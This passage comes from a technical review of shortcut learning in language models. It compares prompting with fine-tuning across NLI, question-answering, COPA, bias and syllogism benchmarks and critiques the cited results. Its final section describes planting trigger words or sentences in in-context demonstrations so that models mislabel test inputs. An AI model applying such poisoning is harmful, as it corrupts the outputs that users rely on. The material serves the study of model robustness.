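| RTE | 30B | 62 | 63 | 61 | 59 |

At 6.7B and 13B, where the fine-tuned models had large leads, the prompted models scored 51% to 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The fine-tuned models scored only 60% to 64%.

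A score of 51% on HANS is weak evidence about shortcuts, because a model can get it by following the overlap shortcut perfectly, by preferring "Yes" whatever the input, or by guessing. The prompted 6.7B model scores 66% on MNLI, so it has some skill, but that skill doesn't carry over to HANS. This is consistent with a strong shortcut, but without separate accuracies for entailed and non-entailed pairs, we can't rule out that the model fails to cope with unfamiliar sentences.

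The difference of 0 or 2 points at 30B doesn't establish that the methods are equal. With MNLI examples, only four of the ten draws of demonstrations gave good HANS accuracy, and the best reached 72.3%. If the other six runs scored 50%, the four good ones averaged about 67%, and the standard error of the overall mean is already 2.7 points, which is larger than either difference.

The transfer gap gives odd results on these data. At 30B with MNLI examples, both methods score 57% on HANS, but the fine-tuned model scores 6 points lower on MNLI, so its transfer gap is 6 points smaller. At 2.7B, the fine-tuned model scores 8 points higher on MNLI and 1 point higher on HANS, so its transfer gap is 7 points larger. In both cases, the method with the smaller gap is the one that scores lower on MNLI. GPT-3's small gap on HANS is also partly due to lower MNLI accuracy, but there the effect favours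 prompting.

The paraphrase results don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning is more robust. The prompted 30B model averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS, below the majority baselines of 63.2% and 71.8%, which come from always choosing the more common label. Its transfer gap of −7.8 points therefore isn't evidence of robustness. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority baseline on QQP. Mosbach and colleagues suspected that their models were too small, since GPT-3 does far better, and concentrated on NLI.

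### Checkpoints and more training data

Choosing the checkpoint by its HANS accuracy helps fine-tuning at nearly every size. At 30B with MNLI examples, fine-tuning's lead on HANS grows from 0 to 10 points, while its deficit on MNLI grows from 6 to 10. So some checkpoints from a single training run can be much more accurate on HANS than others, and accuracy on the ordinary test doesn't reliably identify them. In some runs, HANS accuracy changed dramatically after about 75 training steps.

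Selecting the fine-tuned model by its HANS accuracy, though, makes a comparison with prompting unfair, because the selection uses the test labels. Even a few labels are enough for this, since accuracy on 50 random HANS pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full set for a 13B model trained on 128 examples. Someone with 50 labelled challenge examples could just as well use them to choose a prompt or add them to the training data.

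When Mosbach and colleagues increased the training data from 16 examples to 128, the smallest OPT models improved on the ordinary test but still did poorly on HANS. The larger models improved on both, whichever test was used to select the checkpoint. Utama and colleagues, by contrast, found that RoBERTa-large got worse on HANS as its training data grew. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the size of RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters. The small OPT models fit that explanation, since they didn't improve on HANS either.

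Other ways of fine-tuning gave similar patterns. With RTE examples, adding a new classifier layer worked less well overall than prompt-based fine-tuning, but still improved with model size. LoRA, which leaves most of the weights alone and trains a small number of added ones, did about as well as training all the weights. This makes it harder to argue that prompting is robust because it preserves the pretrained weights, since LoRA also preserves most of them and has so far shown no benefit from doing so.

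### Two older families and one part of HANS

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of open models. When they chose checkpoints by RTE performance, fine-tuning beat few-shot prompting on HANS by 2 points at 410M parameters, 5 at 1.4B, 8 at 6.9B and 6 at 12B, and the two methods tied at 2.8B. So the result isn't specific to OPT. But both families are old, and neither was trained to follow instructions. Weber and colleagues found that such training makes prompted models more robust.

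OPT accepts at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 32 RTE examples exceed that limit. The study therefore used at most 32 demonstrations for prompting, and 16 for RTE. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and the study used up to 128 examples for it. Current models accept far longer prompts, so a matched comparison with hundreds of demonstrations is now possible.

The choice of challenge test matters more for evaluating shortcuts. Mosbach and colleagues used only the lexical-overlap part of HANS, because preliminary experiments showed similar trends on the other parts. But GPT-3 performed well on lexical overlap, and its large gaps between subsets were on the subsequence and constituent parts. A matched comparison on those two parts would be a harder test for prompting.

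They also reported only overall accuracy on this part of HANS, which can hide a large gap between subsets. A fine-tuned model with 60% accuracy might get 95% of the entailed pairs right and 25% of the non-entailed ones.

### RoBERTa-large fine-tuned through a prompt

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, reported the two halves of HANS separately. "Prompt-based" in the title means prompt-based fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label and averaged three runs. This training changed the model's weights, so the results don't show whether a frozen model with demonstrations in its prompt would behave the same way.

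Some of the models learned from MNLI and others from SNLI, an older NLI corpus with the same three labels.

| Training examples | Part of HANS | Entailed (shortcut-supported) | Non-entailed (shortcut-countered) | Subset gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0 | 9.3 | 89.7 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6 | 3.9 | 95.7 |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4 | 8.9 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | Average | 98.7 | 7.4 | 91.3 |
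| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8 | 57.0 | 30.8 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9 | 20.6 | 70.3 |
| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3 | 17.6 | 77.7 |
| SNLI | Average | 91.3 | 31.7 | 59.6 |

When fine-tuned on 48 MNLI examples, the model has a slightly larger subset gap than the 85 points of BERT-base trained on all of MNLI. Fine-tuning on very little data evidently does not prevent a model from learning shortcuts.

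The source of the shortcut is less clear. A random draw of 48 MNLI pairs has only about a 23% chance of including even one that clearly supports the overlap shortcut, based on McCoy and colleagues' count. The model more likely learned the weaker association between partial overlap and entailment, or already had the tendency from pretraining.

A general preference for "entailment" can't explain the whole result. The MNLI-trained model scored 66.7% on MNLI. Even if all its errors there had been false "entailment" labels, it would have mislabeled about half of the non-entailed pairs, compared with 93% on HANS.

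Kavumba and colleagues then shuffled the words within each HANS pair, which destroys the meaning but keeps the overlap. The MNLI-trained model still answered "entailment" about nine times out of ten, so word order had little influence on its answers. On the lexical-overlap part, however, the SNLI-trained model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 57.0% to 16.7%, so it had apparently been using word order to reject some of those pairs. The 57.0% figure is unstable, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points across three runs.

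Model size may explain why these results look so much worse than those for the larger OPT models. RoBERTa-large averages about 53% over the two halves of HANS, and the fine-tuned OPT model of similar size scored 50% to 52% on the lexical-overlap part. Overall accuracy can't show whether the subset gap shrinks in larger models fine-tuned this way.

#### Two kinds of cue in COPA

Kavumba and colleagues also used COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), in which a model reads a sentence and picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. They looked for cues that link the sentence to the right answer, as word overlap does in NLI, and for cues in the answers alone, such as a word that occurs mostly in correct answers.

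To find the linking cues, they scrambled the words of the answer choices and trained RoBERTa models on the scrambled text, which still reached 78% accuracy. They classified a question as having the cue if most of these models solved it, and as lacking the cue otherwise. They then tested models fine-tuned on normal COPA questions on both groups.

| Training examples | Linking cue present | Linking cue absent | Answer-only cue present | Answer-only cue absent |
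|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0 | 55.7 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| 32 | 82.4 | 53.5 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| 100 | 87.9 | 54.2 | 84.6 | 80.0 |

The gap for linking cues is 27 points with 8 examples and 34 with 100. For answer-only cues, it is under 2 points with up to 32 examples and 4.6 points with 100. So a model can depend on one kind of cue and hardly at all on another in the same dataset. Part of the larger gap may be due to difficulty, since questions that RoBERTa gets wrong with scrambled answers may also be hard for it with normal ones.

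#### The 90.1% hypothesis-only score

To test for answer-only cues in NLI, Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses without their premises. It scored 90.1% on MNLI, compared with 53.9% for a simpler classifier in earlier work. Whether a hypothesis follows depends on the premise, so a model given only the hypothesis should not score much above 53.9%.

The 90.1% accuracy on MNLI without the premise is hard to believe, even though a better classifier could find more cues. RoBERTa-large scores 89.1% on MNLI in Tu and colleagues' experiments when it can read both sentences, and removing the premise should not raise accuracy. The method that produced the 90.1% gave a much more plausible 71.9% on SNLI, only 4.9 points above the earlier figure.

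Kavumba and colleagues split the MNLI test set by whether most hypothesis-only models solved each pair. The solved pairs formed the group with cues, which left only about a tenth of the test set in the group without cues. Their prompt-based model scored 69.5% on pairs with cues and 38.6% on pairs without them. This 31-point gap is only as reliable as the split. The HANS results don't depend on the split and are the stronger part of the paper.

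### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has made the comparison with much more capable models, but mostly without measuring shortcuts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning it on them or by putting the training documents in its prompt. When the dataset was very large, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. They then asked the model about things that followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

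Prompting usually did better than fine-tuning. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, and for some of them the name always comes before the description. The test gives the description and asks the model to pick the right name from four options. The prompted model was nearly perfect. The fine-tuned model scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training.

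This error looks a lot like shortcut learning, because the fine-tuned model chose names by their position in the training text, regardless of the description it was given. On syllogisms, the fine-tuned model did somewhat better than chance, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple word associations happen to give the right answer for some forms. The prompted model was much stronger on most forms, where those associations don't give the right answer.

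Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on a larger set of 2,200 documents about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. Prompting hardly helped on questions about categories for which the training data gave only one fact. Fine-tuning matched or sometimes outperformed prompting when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the training documents and added these to the training data. So fine-tuning's failure came at least partly from what the training data contained.

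The study shows that a strong model can use information in its prompt more flexibly than the same information learned through fine-tuning, but it does not reverse the OPT results. The prompted Gemini model could look up the relevant facts in its prompt at test time, whereas a demonstration of an NLI pair contains no facts about the next pair. The prompts were also far longer than a few-shot prompt.

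*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* found that the two methods generalised about equally well on artificial languages, but that fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar data on the NLI dataset MNLI, in agreement with Mosbach and colleagues. The researchers somewhat distrust the MNLI result, because models may have seen the dataset in pretraining and because the line between familiar and unfamiliar data is vague in natural language.

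Their results on the artificial languages also suggest caution about OPT. They scored how well each model distinguished valid strings from strings with one small error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With enough training strings, such as 512, all 18 fine-tuned models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. OPT scored 0.64 and Pythia 0.61. Mosbach and colleagues may therefore have tested prompting on two families that are comparatively bad at learning from a prompt. Newer models did not always do better, though, since Llama 2 outscored Llama 3.

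The paper also criticises several of the studies that favour prompting. Awadalla and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their models for only two to five passes, and longer training might have improved them. This criticism applies less to Si and colleagues, who trained their baselines for 20 passes.

#### Demonstrations that widen a gap

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, come closer to measuring a subset gap. They used an ordinary version of PrOntoQA, a set of short logic problems, and an "anti-sense" version with the terms swapped to make unlikely scenarios. A model that answers from general knowledge should be less accurate on the anti-sense version.

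When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without demonstrations, it scored 86.5% on the ordinary problems and 80.3% on the anti-sense ones. Adding demonstrations left the first score unchanged but lowered the second to 73.5%, widening the gap from 6 points to 13. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, demonstrations widened the gap from 13 points to nearly 16. Each model was the same in both conditions, so the demonstrations are the likely cause. The effect isn't general, since GPT-4o's gap stayed under 2 points on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect.

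Fine-tuning produced a much bigger gap in a different model. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 100 ordinary problems to give only the answer, scored 99.8% on ordinary problems and 61.5% on anti-sense ones. Training on 90% of the data widened the gap slightly, to 42 points. This isn't a fair comparison of the methods, because Qwen2.5-3B is far smaller than GPT-4o. But Gui and Ji shrank the gap to 5 points, still fine-tuning on 100 examples, by replacing the terms with random letters in both training and testing. The model then scored 89.0% on ordinary problems and 83.8% on anti-sense ones. For this model, at least, much of the gap came from the wording of the training examples.

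### Social bias

A model that answers from a stereotype is also relying on an association that the question doesn't justify. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested three models on loaded questions, such as whether men or women are lazier. They counted an answer as biased if it picked a group, agreed with the stereotype or tried to justify it. The table shows the percentage of unbiased answers.

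| Model | Original | With demonstrations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7 | 40.8 | 88.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.0 | 68.8 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 54.9 | 61.0 | 87.6 |

Demonstrations of unbiased answers made two of the three models worse, while fine-tuning improved all three. The models are the same in each row, but the prompt had seven demonstrations and the fine-tuning set had 5,390 examples, half of them loaded questions and half ordinary factual ones. Salimian and colleagues also tried only one set of demonstrations, so another set might have done better.

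The fine-tuned models may have learned to recognise question templates rather than to answer fairly. Their training paired loaded questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and the test questions came from the same templates, so a model could score well by using this shortcut. The models didn't refuse every question, since accuracy on factual questions fell by less than 2 points in all three.

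The evidence on this topic is mixed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin in which prompting reduced bias more than fine-tuning did. Its explanation is that fine-tuning made the models forget some of their general language ability.

### A parallel from image classification

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, found a similar limit in classifiers built on large pretrained models that match images with text. When a misleading feature was correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data, zero-shot and few-shot use of these models was no more robust than ordinary training. Larger models and more pretraining data didn't help. However, the models were good at identifying the misleading feature when prompted to. Setlur and colleagues used those predictions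 to sort the training examples into groups, then trained a classifier to do equally well on each group. This worked nearly as well as having people label the feature.

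## Splitting ordinary test sets by what a shortcut predicts

Challenge sets such as HANS take work to build, and their odd sentences can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Another way to find a subset gap is to split an ordinary test set into two groups by a suspected cue and compare accuracy on them. This requires no new examples and works for any cue that a program can compute. According to *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, models can reach human-level accuracy on questions where a shortcut works while doing worse on those where it fails. The method's weakness is that the two groups usually differ in more than the cue.

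### From a suspected cue to a Prediction bias

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a fixed procedure and applied it to SQuAD, where each answer is a run of words from the passage.

1. A short program, which they call a heuristic, gives every test question a number for the suspected cue, such as the length of the correct answer.
2. A threshold on that number splits the questions into two groups.
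3. The evaluation draws 800 questions at random from one group and computes the share that the model answers with exactly the right words. It does this 100 times, then repeats the process for the other group.
4. For each group, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 100 scores give an interval.
5. The Prediction bias is the distance between the two intervals, or zero if they overlap.

Suppose one group's interval runs from 82% to 88% and the other's from 70% to 76%. The midpoints are 12 points apart, but the Prediction bias is only 82 − 76, or 6 points.

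With samples of 800 and accuracies around 80%, the intervals remove 5 or 6 points from any gap, so a real gap of 4 points would count as zero. A positive Prediction bias is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a zero doesn't show that a model ignores the cue.

The choice of threshold introduces an error in the other direction. Mikula and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave the largest Prediction bias for BERT-base, using the same SQuAD questions for this choice and for their reported results. The largest of many noisy values tends to be an overestimate, so BERT's figures are probably somewhat too high. They applied BERT's thresholds to the other models, whose own largest values could be higher than those reported.

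### Seven cues in SQuAD

One of the seven cues is the position of the answer. The program splits the passage into sentences and records which one contains the answer. Earlier research found that models can learn to favor answers in the first two sentences. A model that does this should do worse when the answer comes later.

Another cue is the number of words in the passage between the answer and the nearest word from the question. For the question "Who painted the ceiling?" and the passage "Michelangelo painted the ceiling", the distance is zero. A model that picks a name near the question's words would get this right, but it would fail on a passage where another name is closer. The best threshold for this cue was seven words, and the weaker group contained 1,651 of the 10,570 questions.

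The remaining cues are the answer's length, how similar the question and answer are in wording, how many words the question shares with the passage, how many names in the passage are of the type the question asks for (people, for a "who" question), and whether the answer comes before or after the question's subject.

The table gives the Prediction bias for five of the cues and the average over all seven. The last column gives exact-match accuracy on the weaker group, also averaged over the seven cues.

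| Model | Answer length | Distance | Similar wording | Names | Shared words | Average bias | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.5 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.6 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 81.7 |
| ELECTRA-base | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 80.6 |
| T5-large | 12.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 83.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 85.4 |
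| T0, prompted | 16.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 77.8 |
| Flan-T5-large, prompted | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 84.1 |
| Human annotators | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 80.4 |

Answer position gave a Prediction bias of zero for every model. Any gap it causes in these models is too small for the method to detect.

#### T0 and Flan-T5

The first five models in the table learned the task by fine-tuning on SQuAD. T0 and Flan-T5 had been trained on many tasks phrased as prompts, and Mikula and colleagues prompted them without further fine-tuning.

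Flan-T5 came close to the human level, but this is weak evidence for prompting because its training had already included SQuAD as one of more than 1,800 tasks.

T0 is the better test because its training excluded SQuAD, and its average bias was higher than that of any fine-tuned model. It evidently relied on these cues even though its weights were frozen. T0 was still slightly more accurate than BERT-base on the weaker groups. Its bias is larger because it did better than BERT-base on the easier questions. The pattern varies by cue, since T0 depended less on distance than any of the five fine-tuned models.

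Part of T0's bias may come from the scoring. Without SQuAD examples, a model can't learn how the dataset's annotators chose where an answer begins and ends, and exact match gives no credit for an answer with an extra word. This would lower scores most on long answers, where T0's bias was largest. T0's developers designed it for zero-shot prompts, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of demonstrations.

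### Natural difficulty and the human baseline

Some shortcut-countered examples are harder for everyone, which was also a concern with Kavumba and colleagues' split of COPA. To estimate how much of a Prediction bias comes from this difficulty, Mikula and colleagues took the three human answers to each SQuAD validation question and scored the annotators against one another, as they would a model. They reported the smallest Prediction bias they found.

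Answer length produces by far the largest bias for every model, but the annotators' bias is 13.6 points, larger than that of any model fine-tuned on SQuAD. Without this human baseline, answer length would look like the strongest shortcut in SQuAD. People and models both find it hard to mark the exact boundaries of a long answer. The answer's distance from the question's words looks much more like a real shortcut, because the fine-tuned models' biases range from 4.7 to 8.6 points and the annotators' is 0.3.

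The baseline may underestimate natural difficulty because it is the smallest of several comparisons between annotators. It also captures only the difficulties that people share with models. For example, a model might have trouble connecting distant parts of a passage without having learned to prefer nearby answers. Its accuracy would then fall as distance grew while people's would not, and the split would wrongly suggest a shortcut.

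The cues are also correlated. When Mikula and colleagues trained BERT to rely less on similar wording, its Prediction bias for that cue fell by 2.6 points, but its bias for distance rose by 2.2 and its bias for answer length by 3. Splitting a test set by one cue also partly splits it by the others, so the results can't show which cue the model follows.

### Better accuracy on other datasets without less reliance

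Researchers often test robustness by training a model on one dataset and testing it on others, assuming that a shortcut learned from the first will fail on the rest. Mikula and colleagues checked this assumption with three methods meant to reduce BERT-base's reliance on a cue. Resampling repeats training examples from the smaller group until both groups are equally large. LearnedMixin trains the main model alongside a biased one, so that the main model gains little from learning what the cue already predicts. Confidence regularisation makes the model less confident on examples that are easy for a biased model.

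They applied each method to six cues, training a separate model for each. The table gives the average Prediction bias for the cue each model was meant to unlearn, and the average change in F1 on three other question-answering datasets. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Training method | Prediction bias | Change in F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | – |
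| Resampling | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | +2.3 |

Performance on the other datasets was worst for the method that reduced reliance on the shortcut the most and best for the method that hardly changed it. In one case, confidence regularisation aimed at distance raised F1 by 7.5 points on Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, while the Prediction bias for distance rose by 1.1.

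Mikula and colleagues attribute the gains to cues that the datasets share. If answers in Natural Questions also tend to lie near the question's words, a model that follows this cue more closely can gain accuracy there. To check, they trained RoBERTa-large on other datasets and tested it on SQuAD. Every bias that the model learned from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one other dataset. For instance, its bias for the number of names was 5.4 points after training on Natural Questions, compared with 0.9 after training on SQuAD. Shared cues could therefore produce the gains, but they may not explain every one, because confidence regularisation may also help in other ways.

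A small transfer gap between two ordinary datasets is therefore poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. Awadalla and colleagues' "effective robustness" is poor evidence too, since a model could score well on their other test sets by using shortcuts that those sets share with SQuAD.

### Inference questions with a familiar conclusion

The cue can also be a fact the model memorised in training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompted models answer "entailment" because the hypothesis matches such a fact. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own another without having bought it. But the second sentence is true, so a model that relies on memory may still answer "entailment".

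They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on 1,784 pairs from Levy/Holt, an NLI set of short sentences where entailment holds in only one direction. To measure the cue, they showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. A pair is shortcut-supported if the hypothesis is entailed and the model calls it true, or if it is not entailed and the model does not call it true. All other pairs are shortcut-countered.

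The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model's confidence in "entailment" separates entailed pairs from the rest. McKenna and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 is random and 100 is perfect, so differences in this score are not comparable with differences in accuracy. For the last two columns, they replaced names with labels such as "location X".

| Model | Supported | Countered | Supported, names masked | Countered, names masked |
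|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

On countered pairs with the names intact, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 scored close to random. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain this, because raising the model's confidence equally on every pair wouldn't change how the pairs rank, so the score would stay the same.

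The demonstrations are also an unlikely source of the shortcut. Each prompt had four, two with a well-known fact about Google and YouTube as the hypothesis and two with an unfamiliar statement about someone called John. One hypothesis in each pair was entailed and the other was not, so familiarity did not predict the label. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the shortcut probably came from pretraining. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) likewise contrasts this shortcut with older ones, which fine-tuned models learned from flaws in their training sets. Brown and colleagues had warned that freezing a model's weights does not protect it from this kind of shortcut.

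Masking the names shrank the gap for all three models, which supports the memory explanation. But GPT-3.5 still had a gap of 48 points, even though it labelled only two of the masked hypotheses as true, so something else must separate the groups. One candidate is a second cue in the same study, the relative frequency of expressions. Models tend to answer "entailment" when the premise uses a rarer expression than the hypothesis. The two cues probably overlap, because general statements use common expressions and are also more likely to be known facts.

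The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one and left the hypothesis unchanged, so that almost none of the pairs were entailments. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it classified as true and 18.8% of the others. LLaMA and PaLM also made this error about twice as often when they classified the hypothesis as true. A hand check found that 9.6% of the altered pairs were accidental entailments, so some of these answers were correct, but probably too few to account for the difference. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

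The size of the effect depends on the data. On RTE-1, which has longer and more varied sentences, PaLM's gap was under 4 points, while GPT-3.5's was 37. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in a smaller zero-shot test on Levy/Holt, where its F1 score was 14.8 points above a random baseline on supported pairs and 5.6 points above it on countered ones.

### Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

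People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) traces research on this "content effect" in humans back several decades and lists studies that found it in language models. Studies of the effect usually use syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

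In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. They counted a syllogism as shortcut-supported if it was either valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable. Twelve models were more accurate on the shortcut-supported syllogisms, and the average gap was 10.8 points.

Much of that gap seems to come from label preference. Half of the items use invented words such as "blargs", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 supported items are invalid and 58 of the 78 countered items are valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the supported items and 26% on the countered items, a 52-point gap, even though believability had no effect on its answers.

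The size of this effect can be estimated from the published precision and recall, which give each model's accuracy on valid and invalid syllogisms. The last column of the table shows the gap those accuracies would produce if believability made no difference.

| Model | Supported | Countered | Subset gap | Gap expected without any belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 43 |
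| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest gap of the 14 models, but it called only 16% of the valid arguments valid, and this tendency to reject arguments accounts for nearly all of its gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows a clearer effect of belief. Gemma 3 tends to accept arguments, which produces a negative gap and hides a belief effect of about 11 points. Across all 14 models, the gap expected from these tendencies alone averages about 7 points, so belief accounts for roughly 4 of the 10.8 points observed. Dropping the invented words would nearly fix the problem, because a model that rejected every argument would then have a gap of only 5 points.

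#### Zero-shot and few-shot results

Poddar and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell from 82.7% with no demonstrations to 79.1% with four, although the four included an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, as a warning against the shortcut. The drop was just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0495). However, the test counted each model three times, once for each temperature setting (which controls the randomness of its answers), and temperature made almost no difference. Counting each model once would leave 14 observations instead of 42, and a drop of this size would probably not be significant.

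The study doesn't report the subset gap for each type of prompt, so demonstrations could have made the models rely more on belief or caused errors on both groups alike.

#### Comparing arguments with the same label

A 2026 competition at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing, used a better measure of the effect of belief. The measure compares plausible with implausible arguments separately within the valid and invalid groups, so a constant preference for one answer cancels out. But the final "content effect" averages this measure with the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which such a preference does affect.

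The content effect also ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors push it above zero. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large it would be for a model with the same true accuracy *a* on all four groups of *N* arguments:

Expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*))

The English test had about 48 arguments per group, so an unbiased model with 98% accuracy should show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, and one with 80% accuracy about 6.5. Kartáč and colleagues compared the competition entries with simulated unbiased models and found that only four entries had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

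## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the prompt's examples

Cues in ordinary text overlap, so splitting a test set by one of them can't show which one a model follows. Planting a cue avoids this because the researcher decides what it is, which label it goes with and where it appears. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues mainly had models label film and product reviews as positive or negative.

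1. Choose a trigger that has nothing to do with the label, such as the word "water" or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
2. Choose a target label, such as "positive", and add the trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label.
3. Add the same trigger to the end of test reviews with the other label.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls below the model's score with ordinary demonstrations and ordinary reviews.

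In the demonstrations, both the review's meaning and the trigger predict the label. A model that relies on the trigger instead of the meaning will label a negative review positive when it ends in "water". The trigger points to the wrong label in every altered test review, so the shortcut's effect appears as a fall in accuracy, not as a gap between subsets of the test data.

The trigger might also lower accuracy just by making the text confusing. Tang and colleagues tested this by putting it in the demonstrations but not in the test reviews. Accuracy changed by less than 5 points in 35 of 36 cases and rose by 6.4 points in the other. When they put the trigger only in the test reviews, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. This second result also counts against label preference as an explanation, because a model that already favoured the target label would have failed those reviews even without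 planted demonstrations.

The table shows results for SST-2 (film reviews) and CR (product reviews). Each prompt had four demonstrations, and the scores are averages over the ten prompts that worked best on separate validation data.

| Model | SST-2, ordinary | Fall with word | Fall with sentence | CR, ordinary | Fall with word | Fall with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 50.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 52.4 | 2.0 | 42.5 |
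| GPT2-large | 63.3 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 60.0 | 8.6 | 49.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

OPT-13B normally gets 4% of SST-2 reviews wrong, but it got 38% wrong with the planted sentence. Several models' accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means they gave the target label to most of the altered reviews.

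The sentence did more damage than the word in all but one comparison. The choice of word may be part of the reason. The paper gives it as "water" in one place and "movie" in another, and "movie" already occurs in both positive and negative film reviews, which would weaken the planted pattern. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the word was also the weaker trigger on product reviews.

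### What makes a trigger effective

In tests on SST-2, accuracy fell most when the trigger came at the end of the text and least when its position was random. Zhao and colleagues had also found that GPT-3 favours answers near the end of the prompt. A trigger at the end of a demonstration is right next to the label, which may make the connection between the two easier to pick up.

The kind of trigger mattered less. Common words, rare words, letter strings and symbols had broadly similar effects. Models also used writing style as a shortcut when Tang and colleagues rewrote text in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. Style is a more realistic cue than a stray word, because real examples with different labels can come from sources with different styles.

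Repeating the trigger within a text made the fall larger, but putting it in more of the demonstrations did not. With eight demonstrations, a trigger in one caused a larger fall than a trigger in four. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can pick up a shortcut from a single demonstration. The result is still odd, because four demonstrations support the rule more than one does. Either the effect doesn't depend on how much support the rule has, or the difference is noise.

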